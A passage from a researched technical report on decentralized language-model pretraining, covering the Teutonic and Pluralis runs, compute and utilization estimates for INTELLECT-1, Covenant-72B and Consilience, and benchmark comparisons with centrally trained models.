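These are one side's allegations. Steeves, who had co-authored the first Gauntlet paper, did not address them in an initial response but promised new rules for owning subnets. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours and then recovered slightly. Dare said Covenant AI would continue decentralized training elsewhere and announce new projects soon.

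The token's fall matters for training because it reduces what contributors earn. If Dare's account is right, the dispute also revealed that one person could stop the payments that made joining worthwhile, even though the run was open to anyone.

### Teutonic: a trillion parameters announced, 8.6 billion trained

The remaining community renamed Covenant's former subnet Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the community planned to train a 1-trillion-parameter model in roughly four weeks.

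The subnet's next documented model was more than 100 times smaller. Its download page, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, gives its actual size as 8.6 billion parameters and its training period as 2 June to 10 August 2026. Contributors worked separately instead of pooling their updates. Each took the current best model, trained it further by any method and on any data, and entered the result in a contest. An evaluator compared the entry with the current best model on the same text, and the entry replaced that model only if its loss was lower by a statistically reliable margin.

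Challengers won 203 of these 2,163 duels. The contest therefore discarded the work behind about nine in ten challengers, whereas averaging their updates would have used some of it. But slow connections hardly matter, because a contributor only needs to download one finished model and upload another.

Dendrite Holdings reports a higher average benchmark score for Teutonic-I than for Covenant-72B, 62.3 against 57.6. This would be impressive for a model an eighth of the size if its training data contained no benchmark questions. But the page doesn't list the training datasets or any check for such questions, and contestants, who could use any data, may have included some. Even if they didn't, the score is weak evidence about decentralized training, because each improvement came from one contributor's own hardware.

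A successor with 110 billion parameters has random weights and has not yet been pretrained, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

### How Pluralis compresses activations

Covenant-72B's successors on Bittensor still needed machines that could hold a whole model. Pluralis split its model across machines, which then had to send activations over the internet during every step. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) points out that compressing activations is riskier than compressing gradients, because errors accumulate as data passes through the layers.

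Their solution builds the compression into the model. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total to the next layer. In Pluralis-8B, this total has 5,120 numbers per token, but Pluralis restricted every layer to changing it along the same 51 or so directions. About 51 numbers are therefore enough to describe everything the layers have added, just as two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space.

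Let U be a matrix with 5,120 rows and 51 columns that contains the allowed directions. Each matrix W that writes to the running total takes the form

W = ZUᵀ,

and training adjusts only the smaller matrix Z. If X is the running total and T is the part the receiver already knows from the tokens and their positions, a node sends (X − T)U. The receiver multiplies this by Uᵀ and adds T back. Apart from rounding, nothing gets lost, because the model never produces anything outside the allowed directions.

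This reduces the data 100-fold. One 4,096-token sequence shrinks from 671 megabits to under 7, which a 200 Mb/s link carries in about 0.03 seconds. The restriction also makes the model less flexible. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that models with billions of parameters trained over 80 Mb/s connections learned as well as those trained in a data center.

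### From Node0 to Pluralis-8B

Pluralis first tried this with the public in September 2025. Its Node0 run trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Participants could use consumer GPUs with as little as 16 GB of memory, according to the project's description, *Node0*. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that the run processed 36.6 billion tokens. That is about five tokens per parameter, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1. This was too little training to produce a strong model, so Node0 served as a test of the system.

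Several machines held copies of each part of the model, and in Node0 they exchanged compressed gradients before every step. The messages were small enough, but Avraham and colleagues found that waiting for them at every step had become the main bottleneck. Gradients change sharply from one step to the next, so a late one is little use.

Weights change slowly, and for Pluralis-8B the company averaged those instead. Every 20 steps, the machines with the same layers averaged 5% of their weights in the background, choosing a different 5% each time, so each weight had its turn every 400 steps. By the time an average arrived, a machine had already trained further, and simply copying the average would have erased that progress. Each machine therefore added only the correction:

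new weight = current weight + (average − weight when the exchange began).

If a weight was 5.0 when the exchange began, has since reached 5.1, and the average is 5.2, the new weight is 5.3.

The copies also complicate the backward pass because their weights differ between averages, and a machine has to compute gradients with the same weights that produced the activations. In a test with a 1B model, sending the backward pass to any available copy left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps than returning it to the original machine.

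### How the 8B run worked

Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Contributors joined the five middle stages, and Pluralis also kept four machines in each of these. About 745 small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, routed the text through the model. Each trainer sent one sequence to a machine in the first stage, received the activations, forwarded them to a machine in the next stage, and so on. The trainers sent more work to faster machines and skipped any that failed to respond.

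Contributors needed a GPU with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM and a 200 Mb/s connection. Of the 330 nodes that took part, 55% used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. But half of these computers had more than about 500 GB of RAM, which suggests that many were servers, perhaps rented ones, rather than gaming PCs. Pluralis mentions cloud providers and GPU marketplaces among the sources of its hardware.

A new node first downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was out of date by the time it arrived. For 400 steps the node only received averaged weights, and for another 100 it processed text without influencing the other nodes. These 500 steps took roughly seven hours, at about 50 seconds each. The other nodes kept training in the meantime, unlike in INTELLECT-1.

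Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, partly because more copies of a stage make averaging less reliable. The run filled up within two days. Of the 612 computers that asked to join, 404 never got in, and the rest waited a median of 5.8 hours.

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues put its efficiency, in tokens per unit of theoretical computing power, at 63% of a centralized H100 run's. Connections faster than the required 200 Mb/s brought no benefit. Machines with longer network delays did less work, but they also tended to have weaker GPUs, so it is unclear how much the delay itself mattered.

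The system coped well with departures. Nodes left 607 times during the 40 days. Around step 40,000, many contributors disappeared at once, and the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. INTELLECT-1's team, by contrast, had gone back to a saved checkpoint after losing 4 of its 12 nodes, but Pluralis had the advantage that its own machines kept every stage running.

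The final loss was 2.41. For comparison, Avraham and colleagues trained the same model centrally for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower. This is a better-controlled test than INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B had, and it suggests that unreliable machines and links did little damage. However, the central model had the same compression built in, so the test can't show how compression affected the loss.

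### How much Pluralis supplied itself

The run showed that outsiders' GPUs can do useful work in such a system, but Pluralis still provided much of the computing power. Avraham and colleagues list the theoretical computing power at each stage, and the first and last stages, which were entirely Pluralis's, had 30% of the total. If the company used the same type of machine in the middle stages, its share of the whole run was about 56%.

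Pluralis's own machines also covered every stage, so the company could assemble the complete model. Contributors could not, because each of their machines received only one stage. Preventing any single party from holding the whole model remains a goal for later runs.

Pluralis protected its run by checking at entry that each machine was running the original software, and by computing the averages only on its own machines. Covenant AI used Gauntlet, which evaluates the updates themselves. This is safer when contributors control their machines, because they could tamper with the software after passing an entry check.

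The two approaches could be combined. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a split model. In principle, this would let a group of smaller machines replace one large server in a run like Covenant-72B.

Pluralis has since made its system less dependent on the trainers. In September 2026 it trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, with machines sending activations directly to each other. It also changed how the nodes coordinate. In the 8B run they had used a directory spread across all participants, and lookups became about ten times slower once outsiders joined. Pluralis describes the 13B run as a systems test. It used about five tokens per parameter, no more than Node0 had.

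## Counting the compute used and the share lost to waiting

Parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of these runs. Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but trained on about the same amount of text. Pluralis-8B is nearly as large as INTELLECT-1 but trained on half as much. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens puts them on one scale. For Covenant-72B, whose exact size is 72.7 billion parameters, it gives

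6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6B | 0.5T | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Consilience | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | 5 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8 |

At its planned 20 trillion tokens, Consilience would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as Covenant-72B.

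These totals depend on token counts, and the published counts are not always consistent. Lidin and colleagues say Covenant-72B's pretraining ended at round 6,190. Each round had 30 steps, each contributor processed 393,216 tokens per step, and an average of 16.9 contributors had their updates included. Multiplying these figures gives 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than the 1.1 trillion they report. One possible reason is that Gauntlet could assign the same text to several contributors. If the lower figure counts each text only once, the run's compute was closer to 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

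The compute estimate for Consilience is more uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest decentralized pretraining runs of 2025, including Consilience. Reaching the top of that range would have required training Consilience on 2.5 trillion tokens, about twice the number Lidin and colleagues list.

The formula doesn't fit INTELLECT-2, which used most of its compute to generate answers, but a generous estimate is possible. The training cluster needed about 21 minutes per batch of 4,096 answers, so it would have processed about 960 batches in two weeks of nonstop training. At 10,000 tokens per answer, training would have taken about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The contributors' machines did roughly four times as much computation, which brings the total to just under 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than INTELLECT-1 used.

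### Checking INTELLECT-1 against its hardware

A second way to size a run starts from the chips. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. INTELLECT-1 had up to 112 of them, lasted 42 days (3.63 million seconds), and reached an MFU of about 36% when its nodes were spread over three continents:

112 × 989 trillion × 3.63 million × 0.36 ≈ 1.45 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is 2.4 times the 6 × 10²² from the formula. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the run always had its maximum number of nodes and never stopped. The run had 14 nodes at its peak but about 10 on average, which accounts for a factor of 1.4.

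Time accounts for another factor of 1.4. The run's 93,000 steps make 930 rounds, each with 38 minutes of computing and about 8 minutes of synchronization. At 46 minutes per round, the run should have taken about 30 days. It took 42, so something other than normal computing and synchronization took up the other 12 days.

The rest of the difference is arithmetic that the formula omits. The cost of the attention mechanism depends on the length of the text as well as on the size of the model. INTELLECT-1 had 42 layers, a width of 4,096 and sequences of 8,192 tokens. By the usual estimate, attention added

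12 × 42 × 4,096 × 8,192 ≈ 17 billion FLOP per token

to the 60 billion from the formula, a factor of 1.3. Jaghouar and colleagues evidently included attention in their MFU. A node processed 105 million tokens in 38 minutes, which is about 35% of the chips' maximum without attention and about 45% with it. They report 43.3%.

The three factors multiply to about 2.5, close enough to account for the 2.4-fold gap between the two estimates. The 6 × 10²² figure is therefore fair for comparing runs, while 1.45 × 10²³ is roughly what the hardware could have done if all 14 nodes had been present and running the whole time.

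The same reasoning can be used in reverse to estimate the hardware of a developer that doesn't publish it. If Consilience trained from mid-May to mid-August 2025, and its chips reached an MFU of 40%, it needed the equivalent of about 90 H100s, or 11 nodes. That is only slightly more than INTELLECT-1 had on average, though the plan for Consilience called for 80 times as much compute.

### How far the runs are from the frontier

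In December 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the largest decentralized models had used 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. This ratio is clearly a round number, since the decentralized runs in Epoch's range differ by a factor of ten in compute. Multiplying the top of that range, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, by 1,000 gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4.

A year later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a much lower figure for comparison. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new benchmark records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which summarizes Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less" and points to a clarification that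 the figure includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the wording allows for the very largest Claude models to have used more, and considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison:

| Yardstick | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of INTELLECT-1 | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 55 | 7 |
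| GPT-4 and its generation | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 330 | 40 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 1,700 | 210 |
| Grok 4, as implied by Epoch AI's ratio | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 1,250 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the parameter count in the formula should be the roughly 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token. Using all 671 billion would make the result about 18 times too high.

Grok 4's training compute is the better measure of how much anyone can assemble for one model, while Kaplan's figure is the better measure of how much it takes to train a model near the frontier. Using Kaplan's figure makes the gap between decentralized runs and the frontier about one-sixth as large. But a decentralized run 200 times the size of Covenant-72B would not necessarily produce a model like Claude, because Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms, and outside developers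 may not have Anthropic's. Even within one company, ability does not always track compute. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, because reinforcement learning improved the later ones.

Epoch AI put the "effective throughput" of the network training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 300 times less than a frontier data center's. The actual training must have been slower, because at that rate it would have finished in about six days, but its 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes took at least 91. The number of tokens per round implies about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which makes the gap with the data center more than 4,000-fold. Epoch AI's figure may be the hardware's theoretical peak, since it is close to the 8-bit maximum of 25 nodes with eight B200s each. For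 the data center, Epoch AI assumed that only 30% of the maximum was usable.

Data centers have also grown since then. Epoch AI (2026) puts the largest known one at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The 160 B200s that could contribute to a round of Covenant-72B are equivalent to about 360 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 1/4,000 of that data center's capacity.

### Time spent waiting for the network

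Jaghouar and colleagues measured INTELLECT-1's efficiency with the nodes spread over different distances:

| Location of the nodes | Computing per round | Median synchronization | Compute utilization | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 38 min | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| USA | 38 min | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| USA and Europe | 38 min | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| USA, Europe and Asia | 38 min | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

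Both percentages follow from the times. For the global network, 38 minutes is 2,280 seconds, so

compute utilization = 2,280 ÷ (2,280 + 469) ≈ 83%.

The chips ran at 43.3% of their maximum while computing, but they did no training for 17% of the round. Their average over the whole round was therefore 43.3% × 0.83, or about 36% of the maximum.

The technical report contradicts itself on several of these numbers. The text and abstract give the global MFU as 36.2% instead of 36.0%, but the discrepancies in synchronization time matter more. The introduction gives a range of 1 to 7 minutes, the measurements show a global median of 7.8 minutes, and another passage gives a global average of 10 minutes. The median and average can both be right, because a few very slow exchanges raise only the average. Total lost time should be calculated from the average, which lowers global utilization to 79%. The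 passage that gives this average also says that communication took only 2 to 10% of the total time, which doesn't match any of these figures for a global network.

Other writers disagree about how long INTELLECT-1's synchronization took. Lidin and colleagues give 8.3 minutes and a utilization of 82.1%, while Epoch AI uses 7 minutes, which would make utilization 84%. The advertised range of 83 to 96% cannot be turned into an average for the run because it is unclear how long the run spent in each configuration.

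Covenant-72B did better. With 20 contributors, each round had 20 minutes for computing and took an average of 70 seconds for everything else:

1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 70) ≈ 94.5%.

INTELLECT-1's network lost about 10 minutes of every hour to synchronization, while Covenant-72B lost a little over 3 with a model seven times as large. Model size seems to have made little difference to SparseLoCo's utilization, because the larger model took longer to train as well as to send. In an earlier test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 contributors, the nodes computed for 4.5 minutes and communicated for 12 seconds, a utilization of 95.7%.

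Utilization depends on how often the nodes synchronize, which developers can choose freely. If INTELLECT-1 had synchronized every 500 steps, its global utilization would have risen to 96% over the same connections. At Covenant-72B's interval of 30 steps, it would have dropped to 59%. The 59% figure is a better measure of how much SparseLoCo improved on the older method than the published figures are.

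Utilization is not very informative for runs that overlap communication with computing. Nous Research reported that communication added no time to the training of Hermes 4.3, which would put its utilization near 100%. Nous Research gave no utilization or MFU for Consilience when it announced the end of that run.

### How well the chips worked while they were busy

Centralized runs also fall far short of their chips' theoretical speed. Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s, and Google reported 46.2% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Epoch AI assumes 30% when it estimates what a frontier data center can do. INTELLECT-1's 36 to 41% compares reasonably well with these figures.

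This comparison somewhat favors INTELLECT-1, because a small model on a single node should be easier to run efficiently. INTELLECT-1's model fitted on the eight GPUs of one node, whereas Meta had to split Llama 3 405B across many machines that exchanged data at every step. A more informative baseline is the same node working alone. Relative to that, training over the internet lowered INTELLECT-1's MFU by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

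Lidin and colleagues don't report an MFU for Covenant-72B, but their other numbers allow an estimate. A contributor processed 30 × 393,216 tokens in 20 minutes, or about 9,800 per second. At 6 × 72.7 billion FLOP per token, that is

9,800 × 436 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Eight B200s have a theoretical maximum of about 18 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the chips ran at about 24% of that maximum during the computing phase and at less than 23% over the whole round. Including the operations used for attention would add about one percentage point to these figures. By this estimate, Covenant-72B had much higher utilization than INTELLECT-1 but a much lower MFU.

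The low figure may have little to do with the internet. The model barely fitted in the nodes' memory, which usually slows training, and B200s are harder to keep busy than H100s. The fixed schedule probably contributed too, because every round reserved 20 minutes for computing, however fast a contributor's machine was. A node that finished its 30 steps in 15 minutes would have waited for the remaining five minutes, and the published utilization would still have counted them as computing. The 94.5% is therefore better read as the share of time set aside for computing than as the share the chips spent computing.

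Pluralis instead measured efficiency by comparing its run with a centralized one. Its 63% includes losses from slow links, departures and mismatched hardware, so it isn't comparable with the other runs' utilization. Covenant AI didn't publish a figure of this kind, but it would very likely have been lower than 94.5%.

### Pauses, restarts and unused updates

Compute utilization describes an undisturbed round and excludes time when the whole run stood still, which was considerable in INTELLECT-1. The nodes computed for 930 × 38 minutes, or 24.5 days, of the 42-day run. That is a utilization of 58%, compared with 83% for a normal round on the slowest network.

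The technical report explains only part of the difference. After normal rounds, about 12 days remain:

- Even if each of the 30 contributors had made the other nodes pause for an hour on joining, the total would be only 30 hours.
- Saving a copy of the model took 60 seconds. If this happened after every round, it used about 16 hours.
- If synchronization took 10 minutes on average instead of the median 7.8, it used another 34 hours.

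These total a little over three days, on deliberately high assumptions. The other nine or so days may have gone to crashes, repairs and steps the team had to repeat after returning to a saved checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how much work they had to repeat.

The 58% is a rough estimate because it depends on the total number of steps, which is inferred from the statement that step 74,700 was "around 80%" of the way through. If the true share was 75%, the run had 99,600 steps and the nodes computed for 63% of the time. Either way, the nodes were idle for much more of the run than the published utilization suggests. Some of the idle time was due to this being a first attempt. Pluralis-8B, a year and a half later, processed about 170,000 tokens per second. At that speed, its 500 billion tokens would have taken 34 days, and the run took 40.

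In Covenant-72B, the larger loss came from work that the run never used. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, but the validator included only 16.9 of them. The other 7.5, or 31%, had no effect on the model. If all contributors had trained equally hard, the total compute was

4.8 × 10²³ × 24.4 ÷ 16.9 ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

of which about 2.1 × 10²³ went to waste. That is more than three times the compute of the whole INTELLECT-1 run. Combining this with the time lost to communication gives 94.5% × 16.9/24.4, so only about 65% of the contributors' time would have gone into computing updates that the model received.

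The true loss was probably smaller. Gauntlet excluded some submissions because they looked copied or otherwise dishonest, and a contributor who copies an update has done little training, so excluding the copy wastes little compute. One operator could also have submitted similar work under several identities. But the estimate leaves out machines that trained but failed to submit anything in time, as well as the validator's own computing.

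Some of the unused work was also deliberate, since Covenant AI wanted replacements ready for contributors who dropped out. But the average number of accepted updates was three short of the limit of 20, even though more than 24 arrived. So in a typical round the validator must have rejected submissions while it was still below the limit. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks and poor quality as reasons but don't say how common each was, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from admitting untrusted contributors and how much came from honest contributors whose machines or software failed.

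## Comparing the models with centrally trained ones

Compute and utilization measure how much work a run did, but not how good the model became. To measure how much decentralization reduces quality, a developer would have to train two models of the same size and design, one over the internet and one in a data center. Both would need the same amount of the same text, equally careful tuning and the same tests.

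Neither the developer of INTELLECT-1 nor that of Covenant-72B did a second run for comparison, which would have cost about as much as the first. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the paper behind Covenant-72B's optimizer, calls an exact comparison at 72B practically infeasible. The well-controlled evidence therefore comes from small models, while the largest models can only be compared with unrelated models on benchmark scores.

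### INTELLECT-1 and the LLaMA models

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with older open models of similar size. Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, are the closest match because they were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. The benchmarks included MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult school science questions. In a third benchmark, HellaSwag, the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

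| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 37.5 | 52.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7B | 1T | 35.1 | 50.4 | 78.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13B | 1T | 46.9 | 56.1 | 81.1 |
| MPT-7B | 7B | 1T | 26.8 | 46.7 | 77.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 7B | 1.5T | 26.2 | 47.6 | 78.2 |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 1.3T | 24.5 | 42.8 | 74.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 12B | 0.3T | 26.5 | 40.6 | 68.8 |

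INTELLECT-1 is about halfway in size between the two LLaMA models, so it should have scored about 41 on MMLU if it were as good for its size, but it scored 37.5. On HellaSwag it did worse than every model in the table except Pythia-12B, which was trained on less than a third as much text. It also scored six points below LLaMA-7B on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

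The training data are a more likely reason than rare synchronization for INTELLECT-1 to handle everyday situations worse while still doing fairly well on exams. It would be odd for rare synchronization to harm one ability and largely spare the other. More than half of INTELLECT-1's text came from FineWeb-Edu, whose educational pages resemble exam questions more than everyday scenes. Meta used a different, older mixture.

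Jaghouar and colleagues call the results strong evidence that DiLoCo works for a 10B model. The results show that the run produced a working model of roughly the expected quality. But a different choice of training text can easily move a score by several points, which could hide a moderate loss in quality from DiLoCo or make DiLoCo look harmful when it isn't.

The chat version's scores are even less useful for this purpose. Post-training raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score from 37.5 to 49.9 and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 8.1 to 38.6. Much of that improvement came from new data and the outputs of a far larger Meta model.

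### One set of tests for three decentralized runs

Lidin and colleagues tested all the models themselves, which removed one source of confusion. They compared Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1, Consilience, two LLaMA 2 models and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360. The compute figures below come from the usual formula, and the last column gives the score expected from guessing.

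| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Internet | Internet | Internet | Central | Central | Central | |
| Tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T | 2T | |
| Compute (10²² FLOP) | 6 | 29 | 48 | 55 | 8.4 | 84 | |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 41.7 | 65.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 57.4 | 25 |
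| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 25 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 25 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 50 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 80.4 | 50 |

INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is 32.7 here and 37.5 in its own technical report because the tests had different formats. In the report, Jaghouar and colleagues showed the model five solved questions before each new one (five-shot), while Lidin and colleagues showed it none (zero-shot). LLaMA-2-7B also scored lower on the zero-shot test, with 41.7 compared with 45.3 on the five-shot one. Scores from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable.

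Covenant-72B is the strongest of the three decentralized models and comes close to the two large centrally trained ones. Its average over the seven tests is 69.6, compared with 69.3 for K2 and 71.3 for LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained with 75% more compute. It scores higher than both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and ARC-Easy, but lower than both on HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande. Some of the gaps are too small to matter. OpenBookQA, for instance, has only 500 questions, so chance can shift a score by about two points.

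Covenant-72B gained its lead on MMLU in the last 1.3% of training. Covenant AI ended the run with an annealing phase of about 14 billion tokens. Over a quarter of these were instruction data, with smaller shares of synthetic text, code and mathematics. The phase raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5, about three points behind K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, to 67.1, while its HellaSwag score fell from 81.4 to 80.6.

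Lidin and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to differences in data and training recipes rather than to the internet links. They may be right, but the same differences could also explain the higher scores. Covenant-72B was trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text that did not exist when Meta trained LLaMA 2.

They also mention that SparseLoCo improved some of the same scores in small experiments with identical data. However, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reports only tiny improvements. On ARC-Easy, SparseLoCo beat AdamW by 0.3 points with a 512-million-parameter model and 0.6 points with a 2-billion-parameter one. Covenant-72B leads K2 by 4.9 points on that test, so most of that lead must have another cause.

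Even with the same test format, small score differences are unreliable. The SparseLoCo paper reports only 61.1 on MMLU for the 72B model, possibly because it used an earlier checkpoint. But it also reports a lower score for K2, a finished model, than the Covenant-72B report does (63.9 versus 65.5). That 1.6-point difference is as large as Covenant-72B's lead over K2.

### Why Consilience scored so low

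Consilience was trained with nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests. Its 24.2 on MMLU is no better than guessing, but MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and Amber also scored about 25 after central training on 1 to 1.5 trillion tokens. MMLU usually requires the model to name the letter of the correct option, which some models learn to do only late in training, so a low score doesn't mean a model has learned little. Consilience scored 76.1 on PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to do everyday physical tasks. However, it scored more than 12 points below LLaMA-2-7B on HellaSwag, and as a 40B model it should have done much better.

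The learning rate might explain Consilience's result. Developers normally lower it toward the end of a run, as they did for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and this noticeably improves the model. Consilience stopped after processing only 6% of its planned 20 trillion tokens, so if its schedule was meant for the full run, its learning rate was still high. A shortage of tokens can't explain the result, because Consilience processed slightly more text than either of the other models and had 30 tokens per parameter, twice as many as Covenant-72B.

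The lack of a final training phase on better data explains little of Consilience's gap behind INTELLECT-1 by itself. In Covenant-72B, such a phase added 4.6 points to MMLU and left the other scores nearly unchanged or slightly lower. Consilience was 16 points behind INTELLECT-1 on ARC-Easy, where Covenant-72B's final phase brought no gain.

The data probably mattered more. About a fifth of Consilience's planned mixture was in languages other than English, while all seven tests are in English. If its 1.2 trillion training tokens followed the plan, roughly 0.9 trillion were English web text, about as much as INTELLECT-1 had. The text differed more in quality than in amount. Nous Research used general web pages and deliberately avoided selecting data to raise benchmark scores, whereas INTELLECT-1 relied on educational pages. This fits the scores, since Consilience was furthest behind INTELLECT-1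 on the two ARC tests of school science and only 1.3 points behind on PIQA.

The later experiments with data mixtures suggest that Nous Research thought its data could be better, though the company has not said that the data caused the low scores.

The evidence on DeMo, Consilience's optimizer, is contradictory. In the *DeMo* paper, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 48 on HellaSwag with the best DeMo setting and 43 with AdamW. The model also did slightly better with DeMo on ARC-Easy and PIQA. But AdamW may have been at a disadvantage, because the team used published learning rates for it instead of tuning them over the full run, which would have cost too much.

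The SparseLoCo paper found that DeMo performed clearly worse than AdamW. With a 512M-parameter model, eight replicas (copies of the model that train in parallel) and 10 billion tokens, AdamW reached a loss of 2.69 and DeMo 2.83 at best. The paper was promoting a rival method, but it also searched for good settings for the baselines.

The optimizer alone probably doesn't explain why Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1. In the same experiments, AdamW's loss fell from 2.91 to 2.69 when the model grew from 178M to 512M parameters and the amount of text grew with it, an eightfold increase in compute. By that measure, DeMo's higher loss is like losing about three quarters of the compute. Even after that reduction, Consilience would have had the equivalent of about 7 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than INTELLECT-1. This estimate is very rough because it comes from such small models, and Psyche's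 DisTrO isn't identical to DeMo.

The test software may also have lowered Consilience's scores. Lidin and colleagues had to run Consilience with different software from the other models because their usual program did not support its design. INTELLECT-1 and K2 needed a special setting to match their training, and the researchers could have overlooked a similar detail for Consilience.

The published evidence rules out too few tokens as the cause and makes the missing final phase unlikely as the main one. Consilience differed from the other models in its data, its optimizer and perhaps its learning rate, so the evidence can't separate the effects of these three. Training a smaller model on Consilience's data twice, once with AdamW and once with DisTrO, would show how much the optimizer contributed.

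### Hermes 4.3, trained twice

Hermes 4.3 comes closer to a fair comparison. Nous Research post-trained it both centrally and on Psyche, where the 24 nodes together processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second. The company reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of standard tests, and that earlier runs had given similar results. It also released the centrally trained version and the evaluation files, so outsiders can check the comparison question by question. The leading RefusalBench score highlighted in the announcement isn't evidence about the training method, because it compares Hermes with other companies' models.

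Both versions started from the same weights, which removes most of the problems with the benchmark comparisons above. But they used different optimizers, AdamW for the central version and DisTrO for the Psyche version. Slow links by themselves don't change what a model learns as long as all messages arrive in time, so if the Psyche version was better, the reason was the optimizer, its settings or luck. Nous Research took its central recipe from Hermes 4, and those settings may not have been ideal for a different base model with longer texts. Two runs with the same optimizer but a different random order of the data would also have produced slightly different scores.

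The comparison still shows that Nous Research could replace its usual method with Psyche and get a model at least as good. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because post-training makes fairly small changes to a model that already has most of its abilities, so a less efficient optimizer can do less harm. In pretraining, the effects of that inefficiency could accumulate over trillions of tokens. Pluralis-8B is the only large public pretraining run with a matched central run, and the central model had a slightly lower loss.

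### What DiLoCo costs in controlled experiments

The most careful measurements come from Google. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of nine sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, using the same data and 20 tokens per parameter. For the seven smaller sizes, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size separately for each method. DiLoCo's replicas synchronized every 30 steps. The table gives the final loss for a selection of sizes:

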